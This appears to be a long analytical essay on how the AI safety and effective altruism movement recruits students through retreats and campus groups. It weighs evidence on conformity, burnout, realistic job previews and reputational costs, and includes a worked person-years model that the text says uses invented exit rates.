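Banerjee also describes treating others much as he had been treated. At the end of an introductory course he ran, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. When he later hosted a retreat for students from four universities, he felt he had failed because nobody left convinced, even though he knew that convincing people was not supposed to be the goal. No one had told him to manipulate anyone, but he had come to judge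 himself by how many people he convinced.

Banerjee suspects, however, that he overestimates the influence of course leaders, and thinks that most people who become deeply involved already held similar views. If so, his group was mainly selecting people, as in Hawking's model, and changing their minds less than he feared. His own case doesn't fit either account neatly, because he accepted the conclusion as fast as Bob but later criticized it in detail, like Alice. Whatever the retreat did to his reasoning was therefore not permanent.

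The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, replied sympathetically. He had felt social pressure himself to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and his biggest worry about his own views was that he might think very differently if he had moved in other circles. He saw why the problem would be worse in local groups, since it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He said short timelines make it worse because someone who thinks the end of the world is imminent will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and, at worst, harmful for spreading misinformation.

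MacAskill thought the field's leading researchers were often less certain than newcomers would guess from the atmosphere, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, were quite sceptical that AI threatened human survival. If he was right, a student who copied the mood of a retreat would end up more confident than many of the experts. His main suggestion was that AI safety become a separate movement. Another commenter worried that this would make AI safety even less diverse, because people who cared about other causes would no longer be there to disagree. Newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly, so the field has moved some way towards what MacAskill suggested, which makes the commenter's worry more relevant.

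Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, said that to make people more willing to change their minds, CFAR deliberately created the same kind of intense atmosphere as student retreats. The commenter considered this inherently risky, but said staff used it only to teach ways of thinking and never to argue for a conclusion. Many of the staff were extremely worried about human extinction, yet the commenter never heard them discuss how to apply the techniques to AI safety. The commenter became much less keen to continue the university programmes after learning that the retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

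The distinction is a good one, because a student who learns how to check arguments can use that skill to challenge her teachers. But participants who come to admire their teachers may adopt their opinions anyway, and some methods make certain conclusions easier to reach. For example, a habit of multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes will tend to lead people to focus on extinction risk. The commenter was also describing what staff intended, which may differ from what participants learned.

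A recruit can look for good arguments after she has changed her mind. Readers of *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes from the Bay Area, disagreed about whether this is healthy. They were discussing a man who adds citations and tidier arguments to his writing before he posts it. One reader was proud of a community that puts social pressure on people to do this. Another called it lying, because the finished text hides how the writer came to hold his belief. If a recruit would give up her belief on finding that the arguments for it were bad, then looking for them is a real test, even though it came late.

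### Experiments on groups

Psychologists have studied both halves of Banerjee's story in the laboratory. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the responses followed the group, although the right answer was obvious. About a quarter of the participants never followed the group. When one assistant gave the right answer, participants followed the majority about a quarter as often. They also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

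Asch's results suggest that one doubter like Alice could matter a lot in a group of eight, because students who share her doubts may voice them once she has spoken. But Asch's participants were judging the lengths of lines, which is easy, and they had no reason to think the others knew more about lines than they did. The future of AI is harder to judge, so a student who goes along with better-informed people at a retreat may be acting reasonably.

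Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean the same way to become more extreme after talking to each other. In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein brought together small groups of residents in each of two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and views within each group were more alike.

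A retreat for students interested in AI risk resembles one of these groups, since nearly everyone arrives leaning the same way. If the students leave more worried than they came, the organisers can't assume the arguments were good. Some of the shift might be real learning, because people in such groups hear arguments that are new to them. But they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour.

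These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none involved careers. They make Banerjee's explanation believable but don't show how large the effect is at a retreat or whether it lasts after a month at home. They do suggest some easy precautions organisers could take, such as asking for anonymous written estimates before each discussion and inviting at least one well-informed speaker who disagrees.

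### The habits of the wider field

If pressure selected conformists year after year, the effects should appear in the field's epistemic culture, meaning its habits of forming, testing and correcting beliefs. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic treatment of that culture. It examines how the community maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices in four areas, which are online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

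They conclude that several overlapping groups, interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk, have merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruiting and research support each other in this community. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on those same forums. The people who influenced her choice of career also supply much of the evidence she might later use to judge it. She may never notice this, because she takes every step voluntarily and finds most of them interesting.

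This arrangement is worrying, but it doesn't prove that recruiting has made anyone reason badly. Most disciplines teach students from their own textbooks and then hire those students. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so their work doesn't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. They also studied the community's practices without comparing recruits who had faced pressure with those who had not.

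*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites this research among criticisms that AI safety's links to EA and longtermism made its thinking too uniform and shut out outsiders. The paper adds that the field has since widened to include subjects such as technical AI governance. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also gave up some of its strengths.

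*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts in the field. Many held traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But the interviewer met more opposition to these views than expected, and thought the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might guess. That is hard to reconcile with a field full of Bobs. However, everyone interviewed already accepted to some extent that AI could threaten human existence. People can argue fiercely about how to prevent a disaster without asking whether it is likely, so pressure to accept the danger would not suppress arguments about prevention.

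Evidence about incentives is more direct. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) looks back on running a grants programme for EA groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from 2018 to 2021. The programme judged groups mainly by examples of members who had gone on to potentially important jobs. Besceli now considers this a mistake because it gave organisers a strong reason to push people towards careers the funder would recognise. Organisers often gave career advice in private meetings, and their own funding could depend on what the person they advised decided. Besceli would be very wary of sending students to a university careers adviser with the same incentives.

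The same essay extends Hawking's argument to people who share EA's principles but not its usual conclusions. Others see them as less committed and as weaker candidates for jobs, so they drift away. This happens to some extent in every community, but Besceli thinks growth targets speed it up because people who already agree are much easier to excite. CEA does some things to counter this, such as holding a contest for criticism of EA, but Besceli regards them as patches.

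Several readers disagreed. One from Switzerland said that organisers there still ask newcomers to question everything and rank causes for themselves. This reader saw nothing wrong with teaching EA's current answers, just as a science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet while encouraging students to doubt. Another reader asked whether anyone should be as confident in EA's answers as a teacher is in how a cell works, and the first conceded that economics might be a fairer comparison. The head of growth at CEA replied that questions don't help anyone unless people act on them, and asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. That request was reasonable, because Besceli had mostly offered personal impressions. But the account of how the grants programme worked is first-hand, and it describes the kind of incentive that would lead an organiser to prefer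 Bob.

*Doing EA Better*, which about ten anonymous members of the movement wrote around the time FTX collapsed, attacks how the community treats its critics. It distinguishes shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate some project 12% higher, from deep criticism, which suggests that prominent people or basic assumptions are wrong. The group thinks EA welcomes shallow criticism but resists deep criticism. Its best example is an entry in a criticism contest that warned of conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry did not win a prize.

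The example is memorable because the warning proved apt, but a fair test would also include deep criticisms that were mistaken. Besceli's essay is itself a deep criticism, and a reader who strongly disagreed with it noticed that it had already received many votes. People in EA also disagree about how much they defer to their leaders. One with long experience of universities thinks academics defer significantly more. Another, who spent nine years in physics and materials science, has found that academics defer less, and complains that people in EA sometimes defer to bloggers with no expertise.

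Checks by other people can catch a researcher's mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting capable AI systems to act in line with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own uncertainties or limitations in some substance. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie judged all the papers alone. The gap may have nothing to do with recruiting, since researchers in many fields neglect replication. But a field with few outside checks depends more on its own members to notice mistakes, so losing people like Alice does more harm.

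### The people it worked for

The best evidence on the other side is the nine testimonials Bergal collected for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Many credit retreats and close-knit groups with getting them into work that she considers valuable. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, made most of his close friends in Harvard's AI safety group. He thinks he probably had to be around clever people who planned to work on the problem to consider it seriously, and that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused". He also traces his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat. Max Nadeau went to a Bay Area workshop expecting to stay three days and stayed six weeks.

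Like Bob, some of these people wanted friends and a purpose. But Kaufman had thought since he was young that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, and Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming, so their groups mainly gave them colleagues rather than their views about AI.

Others behaved much more like Alice. Catherine Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends in Oxford's EA group. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, first came across these ideas at 14 and still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" at university. He spent a year on three internships to find out whether the work suited him, and considers one of them of little use. Ryan Kidd sent an organiser of the MATS training programme a document explaining how he would improve it. The organisers invited him to join them, whereas Hawking's Alice received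 the opposite response to her criticism. Kidd now runs the programme.

Two of the testimonials mention Icecone, the expensive 2022 workshop. Kidd met leading researchers and funders there, though he says his university group and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* influenced him more. Aric Floyd took the expense as a sign of his own importance.

Floyd was right that he could learn something from the money. People rarely spend heavily on someone they consider unimportant, so the organisers evidently thought he could contribute. But they would have spent the same amount if they had been sincerely mistaken about AI. A guest who treats their hospitality as evidence that the danger is real has confused the organisers' confidence with the quality of their reasons. The mistake is easy to make when the same people tell him that he matters and that the world may end. Floyd doesn't seem to have accepted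 everything he heard, since he left less convinced that theoretical alignment work was the way to proceed.

These stories refute the extreme view that intense recruiting attracts only conformists. They can't show how often it attracts them, because Bergal chose people she thinks are doing important work and admits to some cherry-picking. The nine successes might come from 30 people who attended similar events or from 3,000. Even if we knew the total, we wouldn't know how many would have succeeded after a quieter introduction. The 2023 survey has a similar weakness.

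Using successes to judge a community's reasoning is also a problem because the people who decide which careers count as successful belong to that community. If the community had a blind spot, a recruit who shared it could rise quickly and give a glowing testimonial, while someone who noticed it and left would probably never be asked for one. Most of the nine also describe several influences, including books, grants, friends and job offers, so it's impossible to tell from their stories how much effect pressure had.

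The critics' departures are no better as evidence. Banerjee left, thought about what had happened and wrote a vivid essay. Students who went to the same sort of retreat, checked the arguments at home and calmly decided to stay or leave had little reason to write anything. People who feel betrayed may also remember more pressure than there was, and Banerjee said that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended. Nine essays by disappointed former members would have the same fault as Bergal's nine testimonials, and comparing the two sets would not correct it.

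### A fair comparison

A randomised trial of pressure, like the one suggested earlier, could do better, but only if the researchers tested the two claims separately. They would first test applicants to a popular workshop before it began, for instance by giving them several short arguments about AI, some with serious flaws, and recording who found the flaws. They would then randomly assign people to either an intense five-day retreat or the same talks spread over several weeks. Both groups would need the same speakers, reading and travel money. Otherwise the retreat might get better results because it had better speakers.

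To see whether pressure changes who joins, the researchers would compare the earlier test scores of those who joined after each version. To see whether it changes how people think, they would later give a new set of arguments to everyone they had assigned, including those who walked out. If they tested only the people who joined, a retreat that drove away the best reasoners would seem to have made people worse at reasoning. The new set should include bad arguments both for and against worrying about AI, and the graders should not know who attended which version. The researchers would also have to follow people's careers for some years, because a small loss of independence might be worth accepting if the retreat produced far more good work.

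The second claim would be easier to test. The six workshops that Kairos planned for 2026 would give about 90 people in each group. If 45 of the 90 who had the slower version could later find a planted flaw, against 27 of the 90 who had the retreat, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The first claim would need more data. If a fifth of the applicants were Alices, each group would contain only 18. At the rates in the invented example, about two would join after the slower version and about one after the retreat, so organisers would need to pool results from many workshops before concluding anything. In the meantime, they could record who raises objections at the first meeting and see whether those people come back as often as the others.

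Researchers in this field may not be inclined to run such trials. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less. Respondents said the main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Money and access should be smaller obstacles for workshop organisers, who already have participants and wealthy funders.

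Assigning students to pressure would be awkward, especially if they had to know about it beforehand. Organisers who already run intense retreats could instead add safeguards at a randomly chosen half of their events, by leaving one afternoon free for checking claims and inviting a sceptic to speak.

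## Whether pressured recruits burn out or leave

A retreat that attracts excellent reasoners has achieved little if most of them are too exhausted to work two years later. Critics of high-intensity recruiting expect this to happen often. Their explanation has four steps:

1. A recruiter uses urgency or guilt to get somebody to join.
2. The recruit keeps judging herself by the same standard, so an evening off feels like letting people die.
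3. After months without proper rest, she is exhausted.
4. She then works badly, leaves the field, or does one after the other.

This matters even to a recruiter who doesn't mind wronging the recruit, because a recruit who leaves no longer makes a catastrophe less likely.

The weak point is the second step, which could happen without any pressure. Someone who reads about AI on her own and concludes that it will probably kill her family may also find it hard to take an evening off. If the belief itself exhausts people, honest recruiters will exhaust them too. The critics therefore have to show that pressure makes recruits more likely to burn out or leave. It could do so by bringing in people who never liked the work enough to continue once the guilt faded, or by teaching recruits that their friends' approval depends on how hard they work.

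### How long the emergency lasts

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, kept meeting people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she argues that what they should give up depends on how long the emergency will last. People can get more done now by skipping sleep, running up debt or calling in favours from friends, but this reduces what they can do later. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to stay up, while someone with a year will probably achieve more by sleeping.

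Salamon wouldn't have been too surprised if the most dangerous period turned out to be only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Even two years is too long to go without enough sleep. Short timelines may be a good reason for a recruit to postpone a master's degree, but they aren't a reason to stop exercising or seeing her friends.

Salamon's conclusion depends more on a second principle, that people should sacrifice less when they don't know how to solve the problem. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so working long hours at a mind-numbing job may make sense. Salamon thinks nobody has such a clear idea of how to make AI safe, which makes wide reading, practical skills and friendships a better bet than wearing oneself out on one plan. She had seen people burn themselves out on "random" machine-learning internships because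 they thought AI risk required it, and several people had told her they had lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of EA or AI safety.

She offers no data, and describes the essay as partly "hard-to-justify personal opinions". The second principle also applies to some recruits more than others. When a safety team needs an experienced engineer for a well-defined task, the engineer knows more about what her effort will achieve than a first-year student does, so the student has less reason to make sacrifices. Yet retreats mostly try to recruit students.

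Urgency can also do people good. Salamon suspects, without much confidence, that some people turn to AI risk hoping it will free them from habits and obligations they never really chose. She suggests that exercising, keeping a decent home and taking an interest in new things are signs that it has helped, while living on stimulants and claiming to have no time for textbooks may be signs of trouble. Organisers could look for these signs in their guests six months after a retreat.

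One reader of the essay blamed burnout mainly on bad jobs, with heavy pressure but little power or support, and on empty promises of community. Salamon liked the suggestion and replied that she had sometimes heard people use the AI emergency to justify leaving others in poor working conditions instead of spending managers' time improving them. She also suspected that people who wanted work done urgently sometimes half-deliberately let newcomers expect more community than they would find, though she admitted this was harder to verify.

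If the reader is right, a bad job can burn out a recruit even if she joined calmly and for good reasons. But the way she was recruited can make a bad job harder to bear. A student who joins after a week of close friendship at a retreat may expect the same warmth from an office where everybody is too busy to eat lunch with her.

### What people in the field report

Psychological costs are common among people doing this work, according to a survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, gives the sample as about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Greenberg says that 60 to 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some respondents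 dropped out partway. Most respondents were aged about 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Of these respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 56% reported guilt. Also, 52% said psychological challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of them. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, and more typically they could still do the job but struggled to rest.

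The survey has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these respondents are more tired than young doctors or charity workers. We also can't compare people who came through intense retreats with those who answered a job advertisement, because the survey does not record how people were recruited. People who had already left because of exhaustion were probably missing, which would make the figures too low, but people who were struggling may have been more willing to answer, which would make the figures too high. Even in a random sample of 80, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

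Greenberg says "burnout" can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. Respondents also chose their problems from a list, and people tend to report more problems that way than when asked an open question.

The interview does make the second step of the critics' explanation more believable. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk had told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that some people feel a high when they first learn about the danger, then enter a "chronic, low-grade emergency state" in which they feel unable to slow down. Rodriguez had felt the high herself. Greenberg suggested that people in a community that values impact can end up competing over who works hardest, which he thought nobody wanted. Rodriguez then admitted that she wanted to work hard partly so that others would admire her.

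He says guilt often gets high achievers to perform, but harms them psychologically in a way that may eventually stop them. He calls it "dirty fuel", a term he credits to Stephen Zerfas. To explain why longer hours can backfire, he treats a person's output as roughly time multiplied by efficiency multiplied by the importance of the work. Suppose a researcher goes from 40 hours a week to 60. If her efficiency falls by a third, she produces the same amount as before. If she is also too tired to notice that her project has stopped being important, she produces less.

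But some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Adam Kaufman, one of the success stories from Harvard's AI safety group, thought he would have been more depressed without it. For someone already frightened about AI, joining the field may be better than worrying alone.

Health care research offers better evidence on the later steps. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* (2026) reviews studies that followed workers over time. Workers who began with heavier demands and more emotional exhaustion were more likely to leave, according to departure records. In one study, 19.7% had left after 18 months, or about 14% a year, while another found rates between 0.6% and 13.1% a year. *The Association Between Job Stress and Intention to Leave in Healthcare Institutions* combines 38 studies and finds a correlation of 0.44 between stress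 and wanting to leave (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But a bad manager could cause both the stress and the wish to leave, and many people who want to leave never do.

Exhaustion probably drives some people out of AI safety too. But these studies of health workers didn't compare people recruited in different ways, so they don't support the claim that pressure during recruitment causes exhaustion later.

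### Telling recruits the drawbacks

Employers have tested the opposite of a hard sell, the realistic job preview. This is a talk, booklet or film that tells applicants about the bad parts of a job as well as the good. Solove (2015), in *Too Legit to Quit?*, traces the idea to two 1950s studies of the insurance business. In the first, Weitz and Nuckols found that salesmen were more likely to quit if their managers had oversold the job. The following year, Weitz reported that turnover in the first six months was 30% lower among agents who had received a realistic booklet before accepting the job than among those who had received the usual one.

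The psychologist John Wanous later proposed four reasons previews might work: unsuitable people turn the job down, and those who accept expect less and so are less disappointed, have had time to think about how they will cope, and trust an employer who was open with them. All four could apply to AI safety. A recruiter might tell a student that many fellows don't find a permanent job, that her first project may come to nothing and that she will spend a lot of time thinking about disaster. If she joins anyway, she won't be shocked if her project fails.

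Phillips combined 40 studies in *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (1998). Previews were generally associated with lower turnover and better performance. More surprisingly, they were also associated with fewer applicants dropping out during recruitment, so a recruiter who is honest about the job may lose fewer applicants than she fears.

The most recent large review, by Earnest, Allen and Landis in 2011, supports trust as the main explanation. People who saw a preview considered the organisation more honest and took this as a sign that it cared about them. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 summary by Michelle Graef for child welfare agencies, draws on this review and three earlier ones. Many of the studies were field experiments that randomly assigned people to see a preview or not. Graef concludes that previews have "only a very modest effect"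 on retention and performance, and that they make the organisation less attractive. Solove's own study of a call centre found less turnover after a preview, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Previews that include a job's drawbacks reduce turnover slightly more when new employees get them shortly after being hired, and Graef suggests this timing to employers who are short of applicants. This could tempt a recruiter to hide the drawbacks at first, but a student who drops out of university before learning them can't weigh them in that decision. The experiments measured how long people stayed, which is only part of what a recruit has at stake.

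The effect probably runs in the same direction in AI safety. Because applicants were randomly assigned, the previews themselves caused the differences, and previews seem to help more when the work is complex, as safety research is. The size of the effect is much less certain, because insurance agents don't expect their work to save the world. The experiments also compared ordinary recruiting with and without warnings, and none included anything like a retreat. They give organisers a good reason to describe the drawbacks, but not to expect that doing so will halve the number of people who leave.

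### Weekend workshops and strict churches

The Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, ran weekends much more like an intense retreat. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied whether people chose to join or were brainwashed, and published her results in *The making of a moonie* (1984). According to BRIN, a collection of British religious statistics, her questionnaires from 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops in the London area and 1,621 who applied to attend.

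A review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984) describes hosts who never left a guest alone and showered everyone with compliments. Only 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Most weekend guests therefore resisted the pressure, though any AI safety group would be delighted to turn 4% of its guests into full-time researchers. Of those who joined, six in ten had left within two years, which is equivalent to losing about 37% a year. This is much higher than the rates among health workers, but people counted as having joined if they stayed for just over a week, so some of those who left had probably never decided to stay.

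*Psychological induction into the large-group* reports a separate study of the church's 21-day workshops. After the first two days, 71% of the guests dropped out, and 9% of the original group eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. An AI safety retreat might likewise keep students who have few friends at a new university, and these students may be the least able to leave if the work makes them unhappy.

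These numbers transfer poorly to AI safety recruiting. The church asked people to adopt a new religion and live communally, whereas an AI safety job pays a salary and lets people live at home. Neither study compared the workshops with a gentler way of recruiting for the same church, so the high losses may have come from what members had to do after joining. The numbers do show that organisers should count recruits after two years rather than at the end of the workshop.

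The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that strict churches are strong because they are strict, which gives a reason to expect the opposite of what the critics predict. Much of what a church offers, such as good singing and help in a crisis, depends on the effort of the other members, so half-hearted members benefit without contributing much. Rules about dress, diet or drink drive these people away and make outside activities harder to enjoy, so those who remain put more into the church. Members of strict American denominations do tend to attend more often and give more of their income than members of relaxed ones. Iannaccone accepted that a church can be so strict that it loses too many people.

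By this reasoning, a group that asks a lot of its members might keep the committed ones longer. That is a serious objection to the view that heavy demands always make people leave, but it is a better argument for demanding work than for pressured recruiting. A known ban on alcohol deters half-hearted people before they join, whereas a retreat that makes newcomers afraid of disappointing their friends draws them in. A group that followed Iannaccone's advice would advertise how hard the work is, much as an employer does when it gives applicants a realistic job preview.

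A research group also needs people who will say that a project has failed, whereas a church can be content with a member who comes every Sunday and never doubts. And some people stay only because leaving would be too hard. If a recruit's friends, flatmates and boss all work on AI safety, she may carry on for years after she has stopped doing anything useful. A low exit rate would then hide burnout.

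### Person-years before and after a deadline

Nobody has published exit rates for pressured and patient recruits in AI safety, so the rates below are invented. The example of Alice and Bob had 60 patient recruits and 128 pressured recruits. Suppose that 10% of the remaining patient recruits and 25% of the remaining pressured recruits leave at the end of each year. A person-year is one person working for one year.

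In the long run, total person-years equal the number of recruits divided by the annual exit rate, which gives 60/0.10 = 600 for the patient recruits and 128/0.25 = 512 for the pressured ones. Over the first three years, however, the patient recruits provide 60 + 54 + 48.6, or about 163 person-years, and the pressured ones provide 128 + 96 + 72 = 296.

| Period | Patient recruits | Pressured recruits |
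|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 163 | 296 |
| First 10 years | 391 | 483 |
| First 20 years | 527 | 510 |
| No time limit | 600 | 512 |

After five years, more of the patient recruits are still working, but the total work they have done doesn't overtake that of the pressured recruits until the eighteenth year. On this count alone, pressure is therefore better on short timelines and even on those most people in the field would call long. Burnout is a good argument against pressure only if the field has nearly two decades left or pressured recruits leave much faster than in this comparison.

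Accounting for training time strengthens the critic's case. If every recruit needs two years before doing anything useful, the organisers should ignore the first two years of work, and patient recruiting then overtakes pressured recruiting in the ninth year. On a three-year timeline, each remaining recruit contributes only one useful year, so pressured recruiting still leads, but by much less, with about 72 person-years to patient recruiting's 49.

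The long-run result is also sensitive to how quickly pressured recruits leave. If they left at 21% a year instead of 25%, they would provide about 610 person-years, more than the 600 from patient recruiting. It also matters when people leave. Suppose half of the pressured recruits quit after one year, as guests who had got carried away might, and the other 64 then leave at the same 10% a year as everyone else. The pressured group would provide 128 person-years in the first year and 640 afterwards, for a total of 768. An organiser can therefore suffer heavy early losses and still have more workers than patient recruiting would have given her.

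This comparison counts an exhausted year of work as equal to a good one. Over the first three years, without the training delay, patient recruiting would produce more useful work only if pressured recruits each did less than 55% as much as patiently recruited people. Exhaustion alone might not reduce their output that much, but it could fall that far if many of them were also less suited to the work, or if tired people made mistakes that others had to correct.

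Even a recruiter who expects only three more years has no reason to exhaust people once they have joined. If good management and weekends off cut the pressured recruits' exit rate from 25% to 15%, those recruits would provide about 329 person-years of work over the three years instead of 296, and about 853 in the long run instead of 512.

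## Whether aggressive recruiting damages the field's reputation

Counting the person-years that recruiting adds to the field leaves out the people who stayed away because of something they heard about the recruiting. Organisers can lose the goodwill of people they never met. A student who walks out of a retreat may describe it to her flatmates, one of them may mention it to a lecturer, and a reporter may eventually ring the lecturer.

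Potential recruits mostly hear about recruiting methods from friends, and if they dislike what they hear, the field loses applicants. Other researchers notice when their students sign up or when a campus group avoids them. If the field lost their trust, it would have fewer collaborators and fewer outside experts willing to check its work. The public and officials get their information from journalists and political opponents, and they may come to ignore warnings they should heed.

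### What students tell each other

Hawking, the critic of zealous student groups, several times heard mathematicians at his university say something close to "EA is a cult". One friend who said so was working on statistics and hoped to give part of his income to charity, though not to anything EA recommended. As far as Hawking knew, the friend had never been to an EA event. Other people had confidently told Hawking that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future income.

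That rumour distorts a real pledge to give away 10% of one's income, and better manners at the welcome stall might not have stopped it. Other students objected to things organisers actually did. One said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to win him over with a speech someone else had written, even if its beliefs seemed harmless. Hawking himself disliked that organisers kept records without saying so. Another friend left an introductory talk feeling that she couldn't be partly involved, so she didn't join. She now has one of the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends, so the world still benefits from her work, but the movement doesn't get her advice or introductions.

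Organisers rarely hear any of this. People who leave don't usually explain why, and if asked, they may give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest. Organisers never meet the people who stay away because of a rumour. An organiser in Cambridge, replying to Hawking, described an exception. At a fair for new students, volunteers at another group's table, just beyond the EA table, overheard about ten groups of three saying that EA was a cult. That was only 1% or so of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed through, but most people who thought the same presumably didn't say it within earshot.

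The organiser asked a few outsiders about it, and they said the free books felt like doctrine and that membership seemed to be all or nothing. Some readers weren't worried. One had collected more than 50 free books from other events as a student, and another didn't want to change useful methods because of a few sarcastic teenagers. The organiser answered that many students at that university go on to be influential in politics and business.

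80,000 Hours thinks it is "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. It admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. It also says the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

The reply is plausible, since Hawking eventually came round, and anyone who follows the news now has many chances to reconsider AI. But joining the field is also rare. Suppose that out of every 100 people who hear a talk, two join because of it, and one who would have joined later is put off for good. Losing that one person cancels half of what the talk achieved, even though such losses are very unusual. To learn the real numbers, a group could ask everyone who stops at its stall for permission to contact them again, then survey a random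 sample two years later. Hawking's cheaper suggestion is to offer pizza to people who dropped out of a course in return for their opinions.

Even a recruit who stays in the field can make its recruiting methods sound bad. Samuel Ratnam, who now does alignment research, told 34th Street Magazine (*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, 2026) that the worksheets on a fellowship for school pupils seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later went back to help run the fellowship. A funder would count him as a success, but a parent who read his remark might not let their child attend.

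The methods can also drive away recruiters. Crystal Lin was co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto. The club received grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and Lin found the club's mentors "proselytize-y". She thought the ideas were interesting but resigned because, she said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

A third former participant in the same article went to the Atlas Fellowship, a summer camp in Berkeley for teenagers. On the last night, an instructor took her aside to argue about whether biology explained men's success in EA, and she ended up in tears. She has kept her distance since. Her complaint is about sexism rather than pressure to change careers, though the residential setting made the argument harder to escape. The magazine gave her a pseudonym because she feared retribution, and that fear is another reason organisers may not hear from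 people who leave.

### What other researchers see

When Mukobi, the founder of Stanford's AI safety group, announced it in 2022, he planned to "funnel" the most promising students towards the field, according to Anchorage Daily News. He was already worried about the "reputational hazards" of a subject that some people considered disreputable, so he wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". A professor who disagrees with a student group is unlikely to think better of it after learning that it chose not to approach him because it considered him unaligned. The policy also deprived the students of critics who could have pointed out weaknesses in their arguments.

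Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained of an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out", referring mainly to online forums where comments from other members replace peer review. He thought the writing was very readable but lacked the precision that comes from expert vetting. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" a conversation about harms AI was already doing. Neither complaint was about how the students were recruited.

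Edwards said academic interest at Stanford was growing at the time. The computer science department was about to offer a class on alignment, taught by one of its postdoctoral researchers. Because of ChatGPT and later models, Edwards had become convinced that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he still considered climate change a bigger threat. His opinion seems to have depended more on what AI could do than on how the student group behaved.

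More recent complaints from researchers are also mostly about things other than recruiting. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. A governance researcher felt that a conference meant for both communities still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". A technical researcher suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academia. The interviews were about research methods, which is probably why recruiting hardly came up. But they suggest that gentler recruiting would not remove some academics' reasons for resenting the field.

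### Campus recruiting in the press

The Washington Post's 2023 report on Stanford was the best-known early coverage of campus recruiting. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* gives its original subtitle as "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students to fight killer AI". Much of the article was about recruiting methods, including the funnel, the large payments to student leaders and the emails that left out EA. But it also covered the fall of FTX, a racist message Bostrom wrote decades earlier, and critics who thought the fear of extinction was closer to religion than science. Any of these could have given a reader a low opinion of AI safety.

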